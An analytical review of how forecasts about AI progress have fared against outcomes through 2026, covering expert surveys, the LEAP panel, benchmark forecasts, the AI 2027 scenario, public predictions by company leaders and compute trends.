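Besides questions about the distant future, AI Impacts asks each respondent to forecast a few specific achievements from a list, each described precisely enough that someone could check whether it had been met. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first set of forecast dates, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported those from the 2023 survey.

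| Milestone | Round | Date for a 50% chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2016 | 2019 | Missed the date; no later win is widely known |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Robots fold laundry in demonstrations; matching a worker's speed still seems to be missing |
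| Write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | 2016 | about 2024 | Reached by 2021 or 2022 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly reached |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Almost certainly reached |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2024 | about 2054 | Reached in 2026 |

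Both "almost certainly" verdicts are based on agents that now finish software tasks that take a person a working week. Another milestone from 2023, producing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician, is harder to score because the result depends on the listeners and the songs.

The Python forecast was good by the standards of this field, with a date two or three years too late on an eight-year horizon. The Angry Birds and laundry forecasts were too early. Laundry needs a robot that handles soft objects, and hardware improves more slowly than software. Angry Birds requires planning and physical intuition on a screen, so its lateness is more surprising. Small academic teams entered programs in a yearly contest against human players, but the large developers took little interest. The missing result may reflect where companies spend money more than the difficulty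 of the game, as with Hypermind's CIFAR-10 robustness forecasts.

According to the 2023 paper's summary, quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones than in 2022. The other 11 dates stayed the same or moved later, so the researchers were not simply more enthusiastic about every item.

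### Unsolved mathematics

In a survey from December 2024, the forecast about mathematics missed by more than any other. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

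Researchers had used AI to solve less famous problems earlier in the year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked five lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, including Hilbert's, Smale's and Ben Green's list of 100. Between January and August 2026, researchers used AI to solve the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, one of Green's problems, and half of another. METR treats three problems as weak evidence that mathematics as a whole has sped up. The survey's milestone requires only one, though, and the Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939.

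In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, described below, gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, an easier condition than solving one alone. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more and a quarter at 30% or less. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year, and about 7% for the roughly fourteen months before the event occurred. The 2024 survey's even chance over 29 years is a little over 2% a year, and about 4% for the 21 months before the event. Both groups would have been surprised, the panel a little less. However, few people believe the yearly chance is constant, and anyone who expected it to rise as AI improved gave the first two years less than these figures.

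Todd, who sits on the panel, had estimated 7% by the end of 2027. He gives two reasons for the error. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach the top so fast, and he thought there was a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, so progress on one would not carry over to the other. The first was a mistake about a trend, but extrapolation could not have corrected the second, because in 2025 there was no record of AI solving famous open problems.

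### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started it in June 2025 and plans monthly rounds for three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the public group are keen participants from earlier studies, and the institute weights them to resemble the US population.

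Many of the panel's questions resolve according to a published number, such as the best score on a leaderboard. Where no such number exists, the institute will settle the question by asking the panel. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, panellists gave the probability that before 2100 more than half of LEAP's members would agree that it exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nine tenths of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

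Resolving a question by vote avoids disputes over definitions, but it makes the forecast a prediction of other people's opinions. The monthly rounds end in 2028, so the institute will also have to reconvene the panel for votes due in 2030 and later.

The median expert gave that AGI vote an 80% probability and, assuming it happens, an even chance of happening by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median forecast, which is easy to misread because the overall probability of the vote by 2050 is 40% (half of 80%). The overall probability reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. The panel's 75th percentile was 2065, so the 50% date falls somewhere in the second half of the 2050s.

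#### A question that had to be reported again

The vote method caused an error in 2025. The institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists estimated what percentage of LEAP members would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest to reality. On average, the experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

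The institute first published these figures as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected to the way the question framed the choice. Its author later pointed out, in comments on the institute's announcement, that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who was nearly certain that AI would be useful but unspectacular in 2030 might still expect 23% of colleagues to pick the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording within weeks, but it never collected the experts' own probabilities, and they can't be recovered from the answers.

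Such effects can be very large. The same critique cites a 2023 survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events to guide them, gave 1 in 15 million.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and the trouble with fifteen problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive-programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

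GPT-5.2 was tested on 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' 14% amounts to two solved problems and GPT-5.2's 33% to five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of five runs from about 15% to 58%. A commenter on the institute's post noted that when the survey opened, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a combined total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five.

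The two ways of counting give very different rates of progress. The best single score rose from one in fifteen to five in fifteen, which multiplies the odds by seven, or 2.8 doublings. The share of problems that at least one model had solved rose from three in fifteen to five in fifteen, which doubles the odds once. The reader thinks much of the apparent jump came from one model catching up with what the others could already do collectively. That is a reasonable objection when measuring progress in AI as a whole, but the forecast was still wrong because the question was about the best single score.

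Small sets also cause a problem when a question counts the highest score that any system achieves. Suppose twenty systems would each solve 15% of such problems in the long run. Each has about a 6% chance of solving five or more out of fifteen, and if their luck were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 72%. The true figure is lower because real systems find the same problems hard, but a record on a tiny set still tends to exceed the ability of the system that holds it. The benchmark's set of problems changes over time, and later sets may be harder, but once any system has scored 33%, the question will resolve at 33% or more.

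Luck explains only a little here. Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight of fifteen problems. A system that solves 15% of such problems in the long run would almost never solve that many. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above every group's average forecast.

### Doubling until the end of the year, then almost stopping

The panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and all three groups expected it to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

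The expert median of 3.4 hours matched the long-run trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours by 31 December. In the error formula, log2(F / T) was zero, and the whole error came from the trend. If the forecasters had used the four-month doubling time of recent models, they would have predicted 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

The same panellists also forecast the year in which AI would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person at least eight hours. Together, the two answers show how fast each group expected the horizon to grow after 2026.

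| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | nearly 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | more than 7 years |

The last column takes the middle of each year as the date. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the pattern is too strong for that to explain it. Every group expected the seven-month trend to continue for the rest of the year and then immediately slow down sharply. At the seven-month pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027. Starting from the Mythos reading, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

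This is the kind of trend damping that Harvey and Reimers found, but they used invented sales figures, whereas this subject involves real money and careers. A group's median forecast for the near future can look like faithful extrapolation even when its forecasts for the distant future depart from the trend by years. A panel asked only about December would have appeared well calibrated to the long record.

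Todd's explanation for his earlier misses is consistent with this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two. He also says he had not fully grasped that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both habits at the end of 2025. However, this is one forecaster's account of himself, and he made the correction during a period when higher forecasts were more accurate.

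### When the benchmark changes under the forecast

In the first rounds of LEAP, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The institute describes saturation as being able to solve a typical problem that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

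The last two numbers must come from different versions of FrontierMath. Faulty problems limited scores on the original's lower tiers to about 57%, so a score of 94% is possible only on the corrected version. The forecasters predicted scores on the original, but the outcome was measured on the later version.

Errors in the test capped scores at 57%, so a score of 40% corresponds to about 70% on a test without errors. With this adjustment, the odds of solving a problem doubled about 2.7 times between December 2025 and September 2026. Comparing 40% directly with 94% gives 4.6 doublings, so nearly two of the apparent doublings come from repairing the test. The adjustment assumes that the faulty problems were as hard as the sound ones, which is uncertain.

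The panel's forecast is still too low after the adjustment. Todd's 32% for the end of 2026 becomes 56%, far below 94%. But the size of the miss depends on the maintainers' decision to revise the problems, which no forecaster could have anticipated. Under the original problems, someone who suspected the errors in 2025 would have been right to forecast no more than about 57% for 2030, and a forecast of 97% was certain to be wrong. After the revision, the first forecast looks much too low and the second looks prescient. Organisers can avoid this by stating in advance which version of a test counts and what happens if its maintainers revise it.

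### A forecast about something that had already happened

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated how much AI might add to the risk of a man-made epidemic. One condition they considered was an AI system matching a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Most of them thought this would not happen until after 2030. Testing arranged by the institute showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

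The experts were wrong by at least five years about a date that had already passed or was about to arrive. They knew viruses and laboratories but misjudged what current models could do. It is hard to call this under-extrapolation, because the test was new and its scores had no trend to extrapolate. In the AI Digest survey, too, some of the apparent error in forecasts of progress came from a wrong starting figure.

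This mistake affected the main result. The median expert put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology threshold. Since AI had already passed it, the experts' answers implied that the current risk was closer to 1.5%. They might not have kept that estimate on learning this, because people can give a high conditional estimate for an event they think is remote, then revise it when the event happens, even if nothing else has changed.

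### When AI would match the best forecasters

LEAP also asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute. ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about real events and compares them with forecasts that a group of superforecasters made in 2024. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two public guesses about when AI would catch up, the statistician Nate Silver's 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's one to two years. A few months later, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

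In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville wrote a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they come close.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are what make them good. The AI systems now answer different questions from the ones those people faced, and the institute adjusts for the difference in difficulty with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time. Many of the questions can also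 be answered from sports or climate databases, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. The systems are given prediction market prices, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The complaint about copying has good support. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants did worse than the market price they were given, and that none beat it after correcting for the number of entrants. But the superforecasters' median did not beat it either, so neither group has shown that it knows more than the market on these questions.

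Metaculus avoids the problem of a frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems in its competitions. The average gap between the professionals and a team of the ten best bots was 20 points a question in spring 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was true in 2025 but no longer is. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026, ahead of every individual bot.

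The panel's question remains open because it required AI to beat the superforecasters' score, not just tie it. Cowen's guess looks much better than Silver's, and 2028 looks late if anything. Several superforecasters who gave that early date had also argued that such a win would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The same effect produced the lucky record on fifteen programming problems, and it makes any question about the best of many attempts more likely to resolve early.

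### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In LEAP's first three rounds, experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the forecasts related to the speed of progress. Where they differed, superforecasters nearly always expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The largest gap where superforecasters expected more progress than experts was on drug discovery. Superforecasters thought 45% of the sales of newly approved medicines in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, while experts said 25%.

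Professional background mattered little within the expert group. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, which it calls similar to chance. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real, but they are too few to support the popular view that economists are sceptical and engineers excited.

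By spring 2026 the order had partly reversed. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for eight-hour tasks, for AI that beats human forecasters and for AGI, which superforecasters expected in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the first and eighth rounds, panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on Silver's ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose most for superforecasters, by 0.39 points, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

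Todd judges that over the eighteen months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The ranking was the same on the AI benchmark questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It is less clear on the panel's own near-term questions. The three groups' forecasts of the 2026 time horizon were within half an hour of one another, and on the LiveCodeBench question, the quarter of superforecasters who expected at least 60% by 2030 came closer than most experts.

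## Public predictions by named people, checked afterwards

People who publish predictions in essays, interviews and posts choose what to predict and how precisely to word it, whereas tournament organisers choose the questions and set the rules for settling them in advance. Anyone who grades published predictions later has to decide what the words meant and how late an event can happen and still count, and either decision can reverse the verdict.

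### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the next few years of AI, with figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on policy at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland had forecast in the Hypermind contest. In the story, a fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for fully automated programming was 2030.

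The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, grades it with a pace-of-progress multiplier. A value of 0.5 means that reality is moving half as fast as the scenario. In simple cases, the multiplier is the time a change took in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The change took two or three months in the scenario and about six in reality, and the project put the pace at 44%.

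In February 2026, the project's overall estimate for predictions up to the end of 2025 was about 65%. This number depends on how the predictions are averaged. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The authors thought computing power deserved less weight, so they combined the results within each category first, which gave 58 to 66%.

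| Prediction in the scenario | What happened by the end of 2025 | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Computing power | Grew about as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| 80% time horizon | Grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | Depends on which of two curves counts |
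| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
| How much AI tools speed up AI research | Scored 17% | Far behind |

The time horizon has two results because the originally published graph contained an error. The time horizon was on pace with the trajectory the model actually produced, but a third too slow compared with that graph.

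The newsletter Second Thoughts misread the 17% as meaning that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI tools were helping when the story began. Suppose forecasters believe that the tools speed up research by 20% and predict 40% a year later, but the true figures are 5% and 25%. The gain is 20 percentage points, exactly as they predicted. Measured from their original starting figure, however, it is only 5 points, a quarter of what they expected. The respondents to the AI Digest survey had also started from wrong figures, which affected their apparent accuracy in the same way.

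Dividing the scenario's timings by its graded pace, 65%, gives a new forecast. The scenario goes from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

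#### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The estimate rose during 2026. A note added in July put the pace at 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90% in August. By September, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year at that point. The scenario has a reputation for extreme optimism, but this forecast was 0.8 doublings too low.

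METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and attributed perhaps 80% of that acceleration to AI, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would be that large by November. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

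The effect of AI on AI research scored worst of the categories in February but was furthest ahead in November. Some of that change is real, but nobody can observe the effect directly. At the bottom of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times. METR also warned in its assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of such AI in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that anyone who had believed the companies' own statements should have shortened their forecasts months before.

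The scenario was also never its authors' median forecast. Its first superhuman programmer appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication, whereas the median of Lifland, one of its authors, was 2030, about 63 months after publication. If progress ran at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, his median would match a little under 40% of that pace. Every estimate of actual progress so far is well above that. The same evidence can therefore show that the scenario was too fast and Lifland's forecast was too slow.

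#### Authors as their own examiners

Authors who grade their own predictions choose which ones to count and how to weight them, and sometimes must also estimate the outcome. The August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power because they were old. That is defensible, but it removed the miss on SWE-bench Verified, so part of the rise since February may come from the change in which predictions were counted. One of the authors also said, in the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that perhaps they should have left out public awareness of AI, their biggest error, since it does not affect how fast AI improves.

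Grading predictions without numbers depends even more on the grader's judgment. The AI Futures Project judged that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk ratings. A reader of the post objected that Anthropic had raised its rating as a precaution, saying only that it could not rule out the higher level.

Still, there is little sign that the authors graded themselves leniently. In February they chose the averaging method that gave the lowest result, and they scored the effect on AI research against a baseline they no longer believed. They also admitted clear misses. For instance, they had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they put the actual lead at zero to two months.

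Outsiders have judged the forecast both more leniently and more harshly than the forecasters themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls an 82% score on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025 "remarkably close" to the 85% target and "one month late". But the score was still below the target, and under the AI Digest survey's one-attempt rule the record had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. The same check gives Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80%, while the forecasters give it 74.5%, probably because the higher figure comes from runs with several attempts at each problem.

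Naam, at the other extreme, compared the scenario with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that its task lengths at 80% success were 111 and 114 times too long. The authors had measured the time horizon on METR's tasks, so their result and his can both be right. How far METR's tasks resemble ordinary work is still disputed. Redwood Research put the gap between the two at a factor of two or three.

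### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo owed part of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote over a weekend in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his assessment was not independent.

Nardo (2026) sorts Kokotajlo's predictions by subject in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and points readers to an independent evaluation on the forum LessWrong and Kokotajlo's own review in the magazine Asterisk. Most of the technical predictions held up. Kokotajlo predicted that programs that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, then agents. He also put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as correct.

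The political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and AI that shifted people's political views. He says he was "probably just wrong" about the last. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its scenario, China merges its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

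Nardo's explanation is that forecasters did well on capabilities because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that politics has no such lines. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts give this some support. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which depended on the choices of companies and governments as well as on technical progress.

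Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* doesn't prove forecasting skill, because people went back to it only after much of it had come true. If a hundred people had written five-year scenarios in 2021, each with an independent 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, the chance that at least one would look prescient would be more than 99%, and people would remember that one. *AI 2027* is a better test of his skill. Readers had already singled him out when he published it, so it wasn't chosen for having turned out well.

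### What company leaders said

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the world was three to six months from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". The six months ended in September 2025. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September.

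On that evidence, the prediction came true at Anthropic at most a year late. But Amodei had not said whose code he meant. If he meant all code written everywhere, a figure from one AI company, whose staff have the best access to its tools, does not show that the prediction came true.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that could use a browser, but the AI Futures Project judged that such assistants struggled to find widespread use. Coding agents did better. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at over $2.5 billion by the following spring. Altman's prediction is hard to check because he wrote "may" and because it is unclear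 whether an agent that programmers direct has "joined the workforce".

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025 it was not, in any ordinary sense of the words. It still fell short in some respects in November 2026, when METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful. AI systems had by then solved mathematical problems that no human had, but Musk had not said that being better in one area would count.

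Anthropic has also officially forecast what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gives this about a 6% chance. He credits the company for making a prediction, but says that it should have defined its terms more precisely and added predictions for the years in between. Without interim predictions, nobody can tell before the deadline whether a forecast is going wrong.

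### Sceptics who expected too little

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, so their errors are harder to identify. One sceptical prediction that clearly failed was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI on open mathematical problems, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. Fourteen months later OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers shows that many of them had similar doubts to Marcus.

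A second failed forecast came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was not sceptical about AI in general. In a 2021 debate, he put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while his opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, put it at 16% or more. The gold medal came in July 2025. Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too may have thought the event unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano was warning that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

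A reader of the AI Futures Project's February grading predicted that reality would lag further behind the scenario every year, as the technology matured and growth levelled off. In the next two gradings, the gap shrank instead. This is early evidence against the reader's forecast, but it covers less than a year, and the list of predictions changed between gradings.

### Todd's review of his own forecasts

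In a March 2025 article, Benjamin Todd wrote that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. He argued that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before an answer, and better software around the models. All four are still working. He also gave figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. In October 2026, he judged about three of these forecasts to be on track and three or four too slow.

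His formal forecasts for the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025, had the same bias. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and his other two forecasts were far too slow. Revenue is the only subject on which he thinks he may have been too optimistic.

His mistake with the most general lesson was habitually extrapolating steep curves in percentage points instead of odds. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points per period gives 12% after four more equal periods, while multiplying the odds by the same factor each period gives about 42%.

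He is unusually candid, but he graded himself at a time that suited his conclusion. The 18 months he reviewed, up to October 2026, ended in a burst of fast progress. A similar review in August 2025 would have included people such as Greenblatt, who had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year and was disappointed.

### Two scorecards, opposite verdicts

Todd concludes that people underestimated AI, with one main exception. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

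AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, gives almost the opposite impression. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 predictions, five of them settled, and only one of those was a hit. The misses include the predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and a 2016 forecast that deep learning would soon outperform radiologists.

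| Settled prediction | Ledger's verdict | Delay as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Hit | None |
| AI writes 90% of code | Missed | At most a year at Anthropic; unknown elsewhere |
| Agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed | A few months or more, depending on the meaning |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | Eleven months and counting |
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed | Nearly five years and counting |

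The disagreement comes partly from different rules for lateness. The ledger marks a prediction as missed once its date has passed, so one that comes true a month late gets the same mark as one that never comes true. Under Todd's rule, a prediction still counts as roughly right if it takes three times as long as stated to come true. Amodei's statement barely passes this test if judged on Anthropic's own code, because September 2026 was 18 months after he spoke.

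Todd's rule is lenient for a fast-moving technology. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so a year's delay amounts to three doublings, or a factor of eight. That is larger than the crowd's error on MATH in 2022, although the two errors are on different scales. But the slow forecasts that Todd criticises missed by more. Researchers in the 2024 survey expected a famous mathematical problem to take about 29 years to solve. It took 21 months, so they were wrong by a factor of about 17, while Amodei was wrong by a factor of three to six.

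A delay can also be measured only once the predicted event has happened. Musk's prediction has not come true yet, and it may turn out to be one year late or ten. Any rule of thumb based only on predictions that came true will therefore make leaders look more punctual than they are.

The choice of predictions matters at least as much. Widely publicized predictions are usually bold, because modest forecasts don't make the news, so a list of them will contain more that are too early than a random sample would. Bold predictions are also settled sooner, since a prediction for 2025 can be proved wrong at the end of that year, while a cautious forecast can't be checked for years. The ledger's open cases include Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away and Demis Hassabis's forecast of artificial general intelligence in five to ten years. Predictions that AI would not do something soon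 can be proved wrong early, as the one about mathematics was, but none of the ledger's five settled cases is of this kind.

Five cases are also too few for a percentage to mean much. The AI Forecast Ledger issue of 15 August listed 12 predictions, with one of the open ones on track. The issue three weeks later listed 11, with three on track. If all three come true and nothing else changes, the hit rate will rise from 20% to 50%.

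A hit rate also leaves out the probabilities people gave. Yudkowsky gets full credit for a gold medal he may have thought unlikely, and Altman's "may" counts the same as "will". A scoring rule like those used in tournaments would give Yudkowsky a better score than Christiano for giving the event twice the probability, but it couldn't score Altman until he put a number on "may".

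## Forecasts of computing power

Seven of the fifteen predictions that the AI Futures Project graded in *AI 2027* concerned computing power, and most of them came true roughly on schedule. Earlier forecasts of computing power have a worse record, although the subject should be easy to forecast because chips, money and electricity can be counted. The best-known trend in the field stopped holding at about the time OpenAI published it.

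### The 3.4-month doubling

In May 2018 OpenAI estimated how much computation developers had used to train fifteen AI systems since 2012 and fitted an exponential trend to the estimates. In that trend, computation doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. OpenAI picked systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of computation for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. For most, it counted the calculations directly. For the rest, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips had run at a third of full speed.

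"AI and Compute" aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which hardly matters when the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 300,000-fold. Its estimate for Google's translation system was much less certain. It multiplied the calculated figure by about 32, a compromise between two guesses about how much larger the commercial version was, which raised the estimate by five doublings.

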